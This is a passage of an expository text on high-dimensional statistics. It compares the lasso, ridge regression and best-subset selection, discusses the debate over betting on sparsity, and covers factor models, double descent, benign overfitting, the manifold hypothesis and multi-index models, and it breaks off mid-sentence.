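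The lasso sets many weights to exactly zero because its penalty grows by λ for every unit a weight moves away from zero. Moving a weight slightly away from zero also reduces the squared-error term, at a rate that depends on how closely the variable matches the part of the outcome not yet explained. If that rate is below λ, the best weight is zero. The ridge penalty is almost flat near zero, so a variable that improves the fit even slightly gets a small non-zero weight.

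The calculation is simple if the variables are uncorrelated and scaled so that the squares of each one's values add up to 1. Let z_j be the least-squares weight of variable j. The lasso weight is then

w_j = z_j − λ if z_j > λ, z_j + λ if z_j < −λ, and 0 otherwise

This operation is called soft thresholding. Here is an example with λ = 1 for all three penalties.

| Least-squares weight | Lasso | Best subset | Ridge |
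|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Best subset selection keeps every weight larger than √(2λ), which is 1.41 when λ = 1, at its full size. The lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, so it underestimates the large ones. Ridge regression divides every weight by 1 + 2λ.

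The lasso penalizes |w|^q with q = 1. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that this is the only power for which the penalty both can set weights to exactly zero, which requires q to be at most 1, and is convex, which requires q to be at least 1. Convexity lets a computer find the minimum quickly without getting stuck at a false one.

With correlated variables, a computer has to solve for all the weights together. *l1 Regularization* (Rosset and Zhu, 2004) presents a theorem that the solution never needs more non-zero weights than there are samples. With data from 60 patients, the lasso can therefore select at most 60 genes, even if more are relevant.

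In theory, λ should be just large enough to cancel the strongest chance match between an irrelevant variable and the noise. If the squares of each variable's values add up to n, this λ is about σ√(2n log p). Dividing by n gives σ√(2 log p/n), which is σ times the largest chance correlation. In practice σ is unknown, so analysts usually fit the lasso with several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest cross-validated error. The λ that predicts best is often too small to exclude every irrelevant variable, because a smaller penalty shrinks the relevant weights less.

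### Good predictions and the right variables

The lasso can predict well under much weaker conditions than it needs to find the relevant variables. Tibshirani and Wasserman give three levels of guarantee.

For prediction alone, the correlations between the variables don't matter. If the analyst limits the total size of the weights to its true value, the prediction error for the training cases' variable values is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

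4σ · (|w₁| + … + |w_p|) · √(2 log(ep/δ)/n)

This is called the slow rate, because halving the error takes four times as many cases.

The lasso reaches a faster rate, with a squared error in the weights of order s log p/n, if the variables satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, this means that a combination of variables can't nearly cancel out across the training cases if a large share of its weight is on only s of them. Two nearly identical genes violate the condition, because they nearly cancel out when one gets a positive weight and the other an equal negative one. Tibshirani and Wasserman think the condition is "unlikely to hold in any real problem", and an analyst cannot check it. Raskutti and colleagues show that normally distributed variables, even correlated ones, will very probably satisfy it if n is at least a constant times s log p and no small group of variables nearly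 cancels out in the whole population. However, gene data often contain small groups that nearly cancel out.

To select exactly the right variables, the lasso also needs every relevant weight to be large enough to stand out from the noise, and no irrelevant variable to resemble the relevant ones too closely. The measure of resemblance is the sum of the absolute values of the weights when least squares is used to predict an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones. This sum must be below 1 for every irrelevant variable.

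Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, with no noise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and have variance 1. A third variable, x₃, is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. These correlations add up to 1.2, which is also the covariance of x₃ with the outcome, higher than the 1.0 of either relevant variable. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1n, the lasso gives the three variables weights of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. It includes x₃ at every penalty that doesn't remove all three variables, so collecting more cases won't correct the selection. Yet the prediction error is only about 1% of the variance of the outcome. If the correlations were 0.4, they would add up to 0.8 and the lasso would always leave x₃ out.

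Correlation can even make prediction easier while making selection impossible. Raskutti and colleagues consider the extreme case in which all p variables are identical. Only the sum of the weights then affects the outcome, and an analyst can estimate that sum with an error of order σ²/n, but no amount of data can show which variable has the weight. When genes are nearly identical, changing a few patients in the sample could make the lasso select different genes with almost the same predictions. The substitute genes will keep predicting well only if their correlations stay the same in future patients, which may not happen at another hospital or after a treatment that changes one gene and not the other. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) warns that researchers often treat the genes in an accurate sparse rule as potential targets for treatment, although such a rule may predict well even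 when the true relationship is dense.

Reliable selection can also conflict with accurate estimation. *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (2007) considers methods that set every truly zero weight to zero with a probability approaching one as n grows. Such a method must discard estimates even when they are several standard errors from zero, so it also discards some nonzero weights of that size. The resulting error is much larger than ordinary estimation error, and the method's worst-case error relative to that of least squares grows without limit as n grows.

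### Exhaustive search and fast methods

In the example with x₁, x₂ and x₃, an exhaustive search over pairs would find the right answer, because x₁ and x₂ are the only pair that fits perfectly. Raskutti and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two cases, three variables and no noise. The true rule uses only the first variable, with a weight of 1. The lasso instead gives each of the other two variables a weight of −1/3, because this also fits perfectly and the absolute values of the weights add up to 2/3 rather than 1. But this failure depends on the variables' scales. If the analyst first rescales the variables to have the same sum of squares, as is usual, the lasso finds the true rule.

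Exhaustive search and the lasso can both reach an error of order s log p/n. For prediction, exhaustive search does so whatever the correlations among the variables, while the known proofs for the lasso require something like the restricted eigenvalue condition.

Better optimisation software has made best subset selection possible, at least approximately, for larger problems. But Tibshirani and Wasserman cite later work by Hastie and two co-authors which found that best subset selection does poorly unless the signal is extremely strong compared with the noise. The method keeps its chosen weights at full size, including the part that comes from noise. The lasso shrinks its weights, which biases the strong ones but reduces the effect of noise.

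### The bet on sparsity

An analyst usually doesn't know whether the true relationship is sparse. The statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman argue for using a sparse method anyway, and call this the "bet on sparsity". Their argument has three premises:

1. The relationship may be sparse or dense, and the analyst cannot tell which in advance.
2. If it is sparse, a method such as the lasso predicts well and a dense method such as ridge regression does not.
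3. If it is dense, no method predicts well.

The analyst therefore has much to gain from the lasso and little to lose. This conclusion does not depend on most relationships being sparse.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman compared the lasso with ridge regression in simulations with 50 cases and 300 independent, normally distributed variables. They drew 10, 30 or all 300 of the weights from a normal distribution and set the rest to zero. The variance of the noise ranged from 10% to 50% of the variance of the signal. For each method they used the penalty that gave the lowest test error, so the results show the best each could do. The lasso predicted reasonably well with 10 or 30 non-zero weights, though better with 10. Ridge regression predicted poorly in every setting, and beat the lasso only when all 300 weights were non-zero. The two methods differed less when the task was to predict a class.

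Fifty cases are too few even for 10 relevant variables out of 300, according to Verzelen's rule. The lasso could still do reasonably well because it did not have to find all 10. When ten weights come from a normal distribution, the largest three typically account for about three-quarters of the signal.

Bien (2016), in *The Simulator*, repeated the comparison with 200 cases, 500 variables and between 1 and 80 non-zero weights, and measured the error in the estimated weights. The lasso was far more accurate when few weights were non-zero. Ridge regression was slightly more accurate when many were, but neither method was then very accurate. The pattern was similar with the penalty chosen by cross-validation. Even with 80 non-zero weights, 84% of the variables were irrelevant, so the simulation did not test a relationship in which every variable matters.

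Theory supports the premise that no method predicts well in dense problems, at least for independent variables. In *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, Dicker (2012) assumed only that the overall size of the weights is limited. Under this assumption, the minimax error is of order p/n for large samples, and ridge regression is asymptotically the best method. This is because, with 50 cases and 300 variables, the data contain information about only 50 of the 300 directions in which the list of weights could point. If all directions are equally likely, even noiseless data reveal on average only 50/300, or 17%, of the predictable variation.

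Whether a relationship is sparse also depends on which variables the analyst starts with. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, writes that many real signals are sparse "when viewed through the right lens". Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman note that adding candidate variables may allow a sparser description but makes the search harder. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) finds that in asset pricing, sparse selection starts to outperform dense fitting once there are very many candidates, so the benefit of adding variables can outweigh the harder search. According to Dicker, researchers have repeatedly confirmed sparsity in engineering and signal processing, but several studies have questioned it for genomic data.

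### Gelman's reply

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied to the argument on his blog in 2013 and repeated the reply in his comment on *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis*, a 2025 paper by Whiteley and co-authors. He compares the bet to Pascal's wager and asks what it means in a world where the truth is dense. He thinks no weight is exactly zero in the social science problems he works on. For example, older people know more older people, and women know more women. With enough data, we would also find that the difference between age groups is not the same for men and women, since there is no reason for it to match exactly. These effects vary continuously in size rather than dividing into a few large ones and many tiny ones.

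In Robert Tibshirani's version of the argument, no method can "recover the underlying model" in a dense problem without a large amount of data per parameter. Gelman replied that a dense world contains no discrete model to recover, so nobody needs to worry about failing to recover it. He accepted that fields such as chemistry are different, because a researcher there may want to know which compounds make up a substance.

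Gelman's reply is a good answer if the goal is a list of relevant variables, but it does not address another version of the argument, which is about prediction. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* quotes this version from Hastie and co-workers, in which no method can do well in a dense problem "relative to the Bayes error", the irreducible error. In the simulation with 300 non-zero weights, an analyst who only wants to predict will still miss more than 80% of the predictable variation.

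A problem isn't approximately sparse just because its effects vary continuously in size. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the largest 10% account for about 44% of the signal and the largest 30% for about 78%. With 10,000 variables, capturing 78% of the signal would take 3,000 weights.

One reader of the blog objected that any useful model assumes some zeros, because it leaves out many variables. Gelman replied that whether the world is sparse and whether an estimate should be sparse are separate questions. He often uses sparse models because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable, though he notes that strong regularisation can prevent overfitting without setting any weights to zero. He conceded that one could call his own opinion models sparse, since they include only a few predictors and their interactions. Using subject knowledge to choose those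 predictors leaves far fewer weights to estimate, so the success of these models doesn't show that an analyst could learn a dense relationship among 10,000 candidate predictors from a small sample.

Gelman's reply leaves open whether prediction from few cases can work when the relationship is dense. Another reader, Brendan O'Connor, reported that in several text-prediction problems a ridge penalty often predicted new cases better than a lasso penalty. This is only an anecdote, but Kuncheva and colleagues also got their best results from linear classifiers that used every variable. The earlier example in which each of 1,000 genes had a mean of ±0.1 is an exception to the premise that no method does well in dense problems, since the error was only 2.6% with 60 patients. Dicker's limit doesn't apply to that example because the tumour type shifted all the genes at once, so they were not independent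 across the two types.

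## When many variables reflect a few hidden factors

The 1,000 genes at ±0.1 were easy to learn from because each was a noisy measurement of the same thing, the tumour type. A hidden factor that moves many variables at once makes them easy to learn from in the same way.

Suppose a single factor h, such as the share of dividing cells in a tumour, drives both the genes and the tumour's growth score:

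x_j = h + noise, y = h + noise

The factor h has variance 1, and each gene's own noise has variance 4, so one gene explains 20% of the variation in h. When p genes are averaged, the factor's variance stays at 1 while the noise variance falls to 4/p, so the average explains p/(p + 4) of the variation. That is 96% for 100 genes and 99.96% for 10,000. The best linear rule is as dense as possible, giving every gene the same small weight, 1/(p + 4), yet extra genes make prediction easier.

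With m factors, the outcome is y = b₁h₁ + … + b_m h_m + noise. The analyst doesn't know which genes reflect which factor, or how strongly, so the method has to find the factors from the data.

### Ridge regression and effective dimension

Ridge regression does this without identifying the factors explicitly. It chooses the weights that minimise

(1/n) · (sum of squared errors on the training cases) + λ · (w₁² + … + w_p²)

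Its effect is easiest to see after replacing the p variables with p uncorrelated combinations of them, each of which corresponds to a direction in the data. The variance of the cases along direction j is λ_j, the j-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Along each direction, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by λ_j/(λ_j + λ). A direction whose variance is far above the penalty keeps almost all of its weight, and one far below it loses almost all. The sum of these fractions is the effective dimension, the number of directions that the method in effect has to estimate:

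d(λ) = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ) + … + λ_p/(λ_p + λ)

If 1,000 genes are independent and each has variance 1, all 1,000 eigenvalues of their covariance matrix equal 1, and the spectrum is flat. If three equally strong factors instead supply 90% of each gene's variance, and the gene's own noise supplies the other 10%, three eigenvalues are about 300 and the other 997 are 0.1, so the spectrum is steep.

| Penalty λ | Flat: effective dimension | Flat: weight kept in every direction | Steep: effective dimension | Steep: weight kept along the factors |
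|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50% | 94 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 91 | 9% | 13 | 97% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 3.2 | 75% |

With 60 patients, the effective dimension should be well below 60. A penalty of 10 achieves this for the steep spectrum and has little effect on the factors, but a penalty large enough to achieve it for the flat spectrum also removes nearly all of the signal.

Ridge regression therefore works well only if the outcome depends on directions in which the data vary a lot. If the growth score depended on the difference between two genes that share the same factors, the relevant direction would have a variance of 0.1, and a penalty of 10 would leave 1% of its weight. The earlier pair of correlated genes, where the second only subtracted noise from the first, is an example. The factors also have to affect many variables. A factor that affects only five genes can produce an eigenvalue of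 at most about 5, so a penalty of 10 would leave no more than a third of its weight. If there are nearly as many factors as patients, the analyst again has too many quantities to estimate.

Economic data often have the favourable structure, because common shocks move many series together. Shi and Wang (2025), in *L2-Relaxation for Economic Prediction*, show that hidden factors generally imply a dense rule with small weights. If the factors are strong, the sum of the squared weights shrinks in proportion to 1/p, and so does the variance that the variables' own noise adds to the prediction. Their method is related to ridge regression. It picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that keep each variable's covariance with the unexplained part of the outcome within a chosen limit. Their applications include predicting the growth of producer prices in China.

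### Why a sparse rule can predict a dense outcome

In *Bad estimation, good prediction*, Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman argue that with hidden factors, the lasso can predict well even when every true weight is non-zero, although it sets most weights to zero. They assume that each factor continues to affect a substantial share of the variables as p grows, and that the variables' own noise stays within fixed limits. The number of non-zero weights then grows with p, but the sum of their absolute values stays bounded. In the one-factor example, p weights of 1/(p + 4) add up to p/(p + 4), which is always less than 1.

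A bounded sum matters because a few variables can then stand in for all of them. Greenshtein and Ritov, in *Persistence in high-dimensional linear predictor selection and the virtue of overparametrization*, use a lemma that makes this precise. If the absolute weights add up to B and no variable exceeds c in size, some rule with only k variables has a squared error at most

c²B²/k

above that of the full rule. The proof draws k variables at random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their weights, and averages them. In the one-factor example, 100 genes explain 96% of the variation in h, almost as much as 10,000. Compare 10,000 independent variables of variance 1 with equal weights and a combined signal of variance 1. Each weight is 0.01, the weights add up to 100, and any 100 of the variables capture only 1% of the signal.

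Bratsberg and co-workers also give a bound on the lasso's prediction error for the training cases' variable values. With the noise level and the confidence level fixed, and more variables than cases, it has the form

error ≤ constant · (m + c₀/p)^(2/3) · (|w₁| + … + |w_p|)^(2/3) / n

where c₀ depends on the variables' own noise. The number of relevant variables does not appear, and the bound falls slightly as p grows. This last part needs some caution. The proof divides the variables by a number that grows with p, and the final bound seems to leave out the matching increase in the weights. The lasso's slow rate avoids this step. It rises only with the square root of log p, so a bounded sum of weights is enough for good prediction from sufficiently many cases, however many weights are non-zero.

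Their simulations had three factors, 100 cases and up to 10,000 variables, with each factor acting on a fifth of the variables. As the number of variables increased beyond the number of cases, the lasso's predictions improved for both training and new cases, while its estimates of the weights got worse. In one test with 10,000 variables, they deleted every variable the lasso had selected and ran it again on the rest. The error on new cases rose by only 9%, though after four such deletions it was 84% higher.

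They did the same with gene data from 289 breast cancer samples, predicting whether the cancer would spread to distant parts of the body within five years. They measured accuracy as the probability that the rule ranks a patient whose cancer spread above one whose cancer did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The lasso scored 0.65 with its first set of genes, about 26 on average, 0.68 with a second set that had no genes in common with the first, and only 0.52 with its fourth. The elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, used about 859 genes in its first set and still scored 0.65 with its fifth. Although none of these scores is high, the remaining genes still carried information when the lasso could no longer detect it, as one would expect if the information is spread thinly over many genes.

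The paper's warning about treatment targets follows from this. In a factor model, the selected genes are stand-ins for the factor, not causes, so changing one in a laboratory would change neither the factor nor the outcome. The short list can still make a prognostic test cheaper, because a clinic has to measure fewer genes.

Greenshtein and Ritov had reached a more general conclusion in 2004, without assuming that a true linear rule exists. They showed that the lasso's error on new cases approaches that of the best linear rule whose absolute weights sum to at most B, even if p grows as a power of n greater than one, provided B grows more slowly than (n/log n)^(1/4). For normally distributed variables, they give a limit of (n/log n)^(1/2). For 60 patients, these expressions are about 2 and 4. They are only orders of magnitude, but the sum in the one-factor example, less than 1, is below both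 values, while the sum for the independent variables, 100, is far above them.

Greenshtein and Ritov conclude that there is "asymptotically no harm" in having many more variables than cases, and that "Occam's razor does not seem relevant for prediction". The second claim is too strong if simplicity includes a limit on the total weight, because their own theorems require either that limit or a limit on the number of non-zero weights. They also say that some restraint is necessary. They do show that the analyst need not cut down the list of candidate variables beforehand.

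### Double descent

Bratsberg and co-workers used 100 samples and left the results for exactly 100 variables out of their plots, because the error was often much larger than for any other number of variables. The same jump occurs in ordinary least squares. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) calculated how the error behaves on both sides of this jump.

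With more variables than cases, infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the training cases perfectly. The minimum-norm rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. Let g = p/n, let σ² be the variance of the noise in the outcome, and let r² be the signal strength, the variance of the predictable part. For uncorrelated variables with variance 1, and for large n and p, the excess error above σ² is

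σ² · g/(1 − g) if g is below 1

r² · (1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) if g is above 1

The next table uses σ² = 1 and r² = 5, so always predicting the average has an excess error of 5. The last column shows results for ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

| g | Variables for 60 cases | Error from lost signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error | Excess error with best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
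| 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 120 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 600 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

As p approaches n, the training cases barely vary along some directions, and fitting the noise there requires very large weights. Once p exceeds n, the rule can fit the same noise with smaller weights spread over more variables, so the error falls again. Mikhail Belkin and co-workers named this second fall double descent.

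When the variables are independent, the error remains high even after the second descent. As in Dicker's dense problems, 60 cases span only 60 of the 600 directions that 600 variables define, so they capture only a tenth of the signal. The minimum-norm rule loses the other 90%, and its error is only slightly lower than that of always predicting the average. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, the rule does not beat predicting the average at any g above 1.

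Hastie and co-workers found that ridge regression with the best penalty always does better than the minimum-norm rule for such variables, and that cross-validation finds an equally good penalty in large samples. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, accordingly attribute the peak to too little regularisation, so an analyst who tunes the penalty should not see one.

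With hidden factors, the error falls much further in the second descent. The following table compares the independent variables with variables that get 90% of their variance from three factors, as in the steep spectrum. The outcome depends on those factors, again with r² = 5 and σ² = 1. The figures come from Hastie and colleagues' formulas for correlated variables, for ordinary least squares or the minimum-norm rule with 60 cases.

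| Variables (p) | Excess error, independent variables | Excess error, three hidden factors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 54 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 120 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 600 | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| 6,000 | 5.0 | 0.06 |

The two columns are nearly the same while p is below n. Beyond that point, adding independent variables dilutes the signal, whereas adding variables driven by the factors gives more information about the same three factors. An analyst who could measure the factors directly would have an excess error of about 3/60, or 0.05, so having 6,000 variables is almost as good as measuring the factors. Hastie and co-workers simulated a similar model with 20 factors and 400 cases, and the error also kept falling once p exceeded n.

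### When a perfect fit does no harm

With 1,000 of the genes driven by three factors, the minimum-norm rule has an excess error of about 0.12, even though it exactly reproduces the noise in all 60 training outcomes. According to Misiakiewicz and Montanari, fitting the data perfectly with p above n roughly amounts to ridge regression on the true covariances, with a penalty λ* at which the effective dimension equals n. For the steep spectrum and 60 cases, λ* is about 1.6, which keeps more than 99% of the weight along each factor. For the flat spectrum, λ* is about 16, which keeps only 6% of the weight along each direction.

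The model fits the noise in the outcomes mostly through the 997 weak directions. There are so many of them that tiny weights can reproduce 60 noise values. These weights have little effect on the prediction for a new patient, whose readings in those directions are different.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. They number the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and define two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

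r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both simply count them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. Provided k* is well below n, the excess error caused by noise in the outcomes is then, up to constant factors,

σ² · (k*/n + n/R_k*)

Overfitting is benign, meaning that the excess error tends to zero despite the perfect fit, if three ratios tend to zero as n grows:

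r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0, n/R_k* → 0

In words, the total variance must be small compared with n when the largest eigenvalue is 1. Only a few directions may have much more variance than the rest, and the remaining directions must greatly outnumber the cases and have similar enough variances for the noise to spread across them. In the steep example, r₀ is 3.3, k* is 3 unless the constant is above about 16, and R₃ is 997. The formula gives 3/60 + 60/997, or 0.11, close to the 0.12 above.

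Overfitting can be harmful even when the spectrum is steep. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², for example, there are never enough weak directions of similar size, and the extra error from fitting the noise does not vanish however large n becomes. For a fixed infinite sequence of eigenvalues that fall roughly as a power of k, Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign only if they decrease barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve with a finite number of variables far larger than n, each with a little independent noise. Measurement noise in the variables can therefore make a perfect fit less harmful.

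Even when overfitting is benign, a penalty can improve prediction. With 1,000 genes and three factors, ridge regression with a penalty of 10 has an excess error of about 0.06, half that of the perfect fit. This advantage shrinks as more variables are added. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that in some factor models with very many variables, the best penalty is zero because the weak directions already regularise the fit.

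Recent work extends the theory to other ways of choosing among perfect fits. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, split the variables into a small signal group with variances around 1 and a large group N of weak variables with a common variance v. For the minimum-norm rule, their condition is that the signal group is small compared with n and that

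v · |N| ≪ n ≪ |N|

where |N| is the number of weak variables. They prove similar results for several other measures of the size of the weights, but not for the sum of absolute values. For variables that take two opposite values with equal chances, the perfect fit with the smallest such sum can have an excess error that grows at least as fast as σ² log n. This rule is the lasso with its penalty reduced to zero, so an analyst who uses the lasso on noisy data should not let it fit perfectly. Earlier positive results for this rule depended on normally distributed variables.

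### Perfect fits in classification

The hospital wants to predict a class, and a classifier can also fit noise harmlessly. In an example with 10,000 genes, each with a mean of ±0.1 and independent noise of variance 1, 3 of the 60 training patients have the wrong label. The classifier weights each gene by its estimated mean and adds up the weighted readings. For a mislabelled training patient, the patient's own contribution to the weights adds about 168 to the total in favour of the wrong label, while the other patients' contributions add about 92 in favour of the right one. The random variation has a standard deviation of about 16, so the classifier almost always reproduces the wrong label. A new patient's readings played no part in setting the weights, so the total averages about 90 in favour of the right type, again with a standard deviation of about 16, and the classifier is practically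 never wrong.

The classifier both reproduces its training labels and predicts well for new patients when |m|², the sum of the squared means, is well above √(p/n) but well below p/n. Here |m|² is 100, √(p/n) is 13 and p/n is 167. If only 100 of the genes were relevant, with the same means, |m|² would be 1. The classifier would still reproduce its training labels, but it would be wrong about almost half of new patients.

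*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the theory of classification as far less developed than that of linear regression, even for linear classifiers. Most results concern the maximum-margin classifier, a support vector machine that separates its training cases perfectly. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) proves that this classifier's overfitting is benign under considerably weaker assumptions about the variables than earlier work needed. The bounds on its test error also change abruptly between two regimes when some training labels are wrong. Earlier studies missed this change because most of them assumed correct labels.

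Much of this theory also assumes that the boundary passes through the origin, but practical classifiers have an adjustable threshold. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) finds that with a threshold, benign overfitting can require stronger conditions on the total variance of the variables relative to n. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the conditions in large samples stay the same.

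## When the relationship is non-linear but still simple

The lasso, ridge regression and the linear classifiers all predict from a weighted sum of the variables. A weighted sum cannot represent an outcome that rises and then falls with a gene's activity, or one that depends on two genes only jointly. If an analyst instead allows every smooth function, Stone's rate applies, and the number of cases needed grows exponentially with p. Some non-linear relationships have enough structure to avoid that rate. The data may lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of the variables, the outcome may depend on only a few directions in that space, or the function may be made up of small parts.

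### Data near a low-dimensional surface

*Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) uses 72 photographs of a car, taken from angles 5 degrees apart around a full circle. Each photograph has p = 110,592 pixels. But only the camera angle changes between photographs, so they lie on a closed curve and their intrinsic dimension is one. The manifold hypothesis is that many kinds of high-dimensional data lie near a low-dimensional curve or surface like this one.

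A single angle determines every photograph, but the curve bends through many directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, needs 20 directions to capture 91.5% of the variance. A method that looks for linear hidden factors would find 20 or more.

Nearest-neighbour prediction can exploit the curve without finding it. Suppose an analyst knows the angle of every second photograph and wants to predict the others. If photographs from adjacent angles are the most similar, each unlabelled photograph has a labelled neighbour 5 degrees away, and using that neighbour's angle as the prediction gives an error of at most 5 degrees, regardless of the number of pixels.

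On a surface of dimension d, the number of cases within a distance t of a given case grows as t^d, not as t^p. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that if the outcome changes at most in proportion to the distance between cases, the squared error falls nearly as fast as

n^(−2/(2+d))

This is Stone's rate for b = 1, with d in place of p, and no method can guarantee a better one. The analyst doesn't have to know d, because Kpotufe's procedure chooses the number of neighbours separately for each new case. It adds neighbours until the variance of their average, which is roughly one over their number, has fallen to the squared distance from the new case to the farthest neighbour.

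Only the dimension near the new case matters. A data set can lie on a curve in one region and a five-dimensional surface in another, and predictions near the curve will be as good as for one-dimensional data. Data in which each case has at most d non-zero variables also have a local dimension of at most d, even if the non-zero variables differ from case to case.

However, the intrinsic dimension d has to be very low, because the number of cases needed still grows exponentially with d. The next table again sets all constants to one.

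| Intrinsic dimension (d) | Cases needed for a squared error of 0.01 | Squared error with 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 10^7 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 0.51 |

The outcome also has to change slowly along the surface, and the surface must not bend too sharply or nearly touch itself. Where two distant parts of a surface nearly touch, a case's nearest neighbours may come from the wrong part. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) assumes these conditions in proving a similar rate for smooth surfaces.

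### Why such surfaces arise

A physical cause such as a moving camera explains the curve of photographs, but researchers also find surfaces in data on genes and documents. Whiteley and co-authors offer a general statistical explanation. In their Latent Metric Space model, each case i has a hidden location Z_i, such as a camera angle or a cell's stage of development. Each variable j is a random function X_j of the location, and the analyst observes

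x_ij = X_j(Z_i) + noise

The functions can have almost any shape. In the special case of linear hidden factors, every X_j is a weighted sum of the location's coordinates.

The model produces a surface under only two assumptions. The correlation between a variable's values at two locations must change continuously as the locations move, and any two different locations must be distinguishable on average across the variables. Without noise, the data then reflect a bent and stretched copy of the space of locations. For example, a circle of camera angles becomes an irregular loop. If the average correlation is smooth enough and depends only on the distance between locations, distances along the surface also match distances between locations.

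Noise moves each case off the surface, but this does little harm when there are many variables. Noise of variance v adds about 2v per variable to every squared distance, as in the earlier example with a single hidden factor. With 10,000 variables, the amount added per variable differs by only about 0.03v from one pair to another, so the same cases remain nearest unless the true distances were almost equal.

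PCA can remove much of the noise before the analyst looks for neighbours. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, an earlier version of the paper, proved that PCA recovers every case's position on the surface, up to a rotation, if n and p/n are both large enough, so having many more variables than cases helps here. Their guarantee requires about four times as many variables per case to halve the largest error in position, and can require four times as many cases too. They think their analysis is too loose to show how large n and p/n must be in practice.

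The second example uses measurements of 5,821 genes in 5,000 flatworm cells. The first two principal components do not clearly separate the cell types. Reducing the data to 14 components, and then to two dimensions with a non-linear method called t-SNE, separates them better and hints at a branching tree, as expected if stem cells develop into many specialised types. Some branches remain unclear or disconnected.

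Wang (2025), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, asked whether the model describes a real mechanism or is only a flexible way of representing data, and whether data could show it to be wrong. Wang also noted that real data may violate the assumption that correlations depend only on distance. The model makes it less surprising that surfaces occur, but it does not limit their dimension. With a sample of 60 patients, nearest neighbours can be useful if the surface has two dimensions, but not if it has ten.

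### Outcomes that depend on a few directions

The variables may fill all p dimensions while the outcome depends on only a few weighted sums of them:

y = g(z₁, …, z_r) + noise, where each z is a weighted sum of the p variables

This is a multi-index model, or a single-index model if r = 1. The function g can have any shape. For example, the outcome could be the product of two weighted sums, each over all 10,000 genes.

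If the analyst could try every possible set of r directions on a fine grid, the number of cases needed to find the right set with an error of ε would be of order

p · r/ε²

according to Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*. This is linear in p, whereas Stone's rate is exponential. But it is still far more than 60 cases for 10,000 genes, so the structure helps with small samples only in combination with another kind of simplicity. If the single direction is also sparse, with s non-zero weights, Bruna and Hsu report that the requirement can fall to order s log(2p/s). For five relevant genes out of 10,000, this expression is about 41, before an unknown constant.

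Trying every direction is impossible in practice, so analysts need a shortcut. The simplest is to multiply each case's variables by its outcome and average over the cases. Most of the theory assumes that the variables are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. Under these assumptions, the average points in the right direction in large samples for any single-index model in which g slopes upwards or downwards on average. Its squared error relative to its length is of order p/n, so an unknown curve that always rises increases the error by only a constant factor compared with a straight line.

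The average fails for y = z², because the downward slope on one side cancels the upward slope on the other. A second method handles this case. It computes the p × p matrix whose entry for variables i and j is the average of

y · x_i · x_j (with y · (x_i² − 1) on the diagonal)

and takes the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute size. For an outcome equal to the product of two genes, a and b, the matrix has the eigenvalues 1 and −1, in the directions a + b and a − b, and zeros everywhere else. These two directions contain all the information about the outcome.

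### The generative exponent

Both methods fail for y = z³ − 3z, whose average slope and average curvature are zero. But without noise, y exceeds 2 only if z exceeds 2, so the first method works if the analyst replaces y with a yes/no variable for whether y exceeds 2.

The generative exponent k takes such transformations into account. For a single direction, it is the smallest degree k for which some transformation T of the outcome correlates with some polynomial q of degree k:

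E[ T(y) · q(z) ] ≠ 0, where q(z) has mean zero

With several directions, a method may find some of them first and use these to find others. The exponent is then the highest degree that any step requires. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, showed that the number of cases needed for efficient learning is of order

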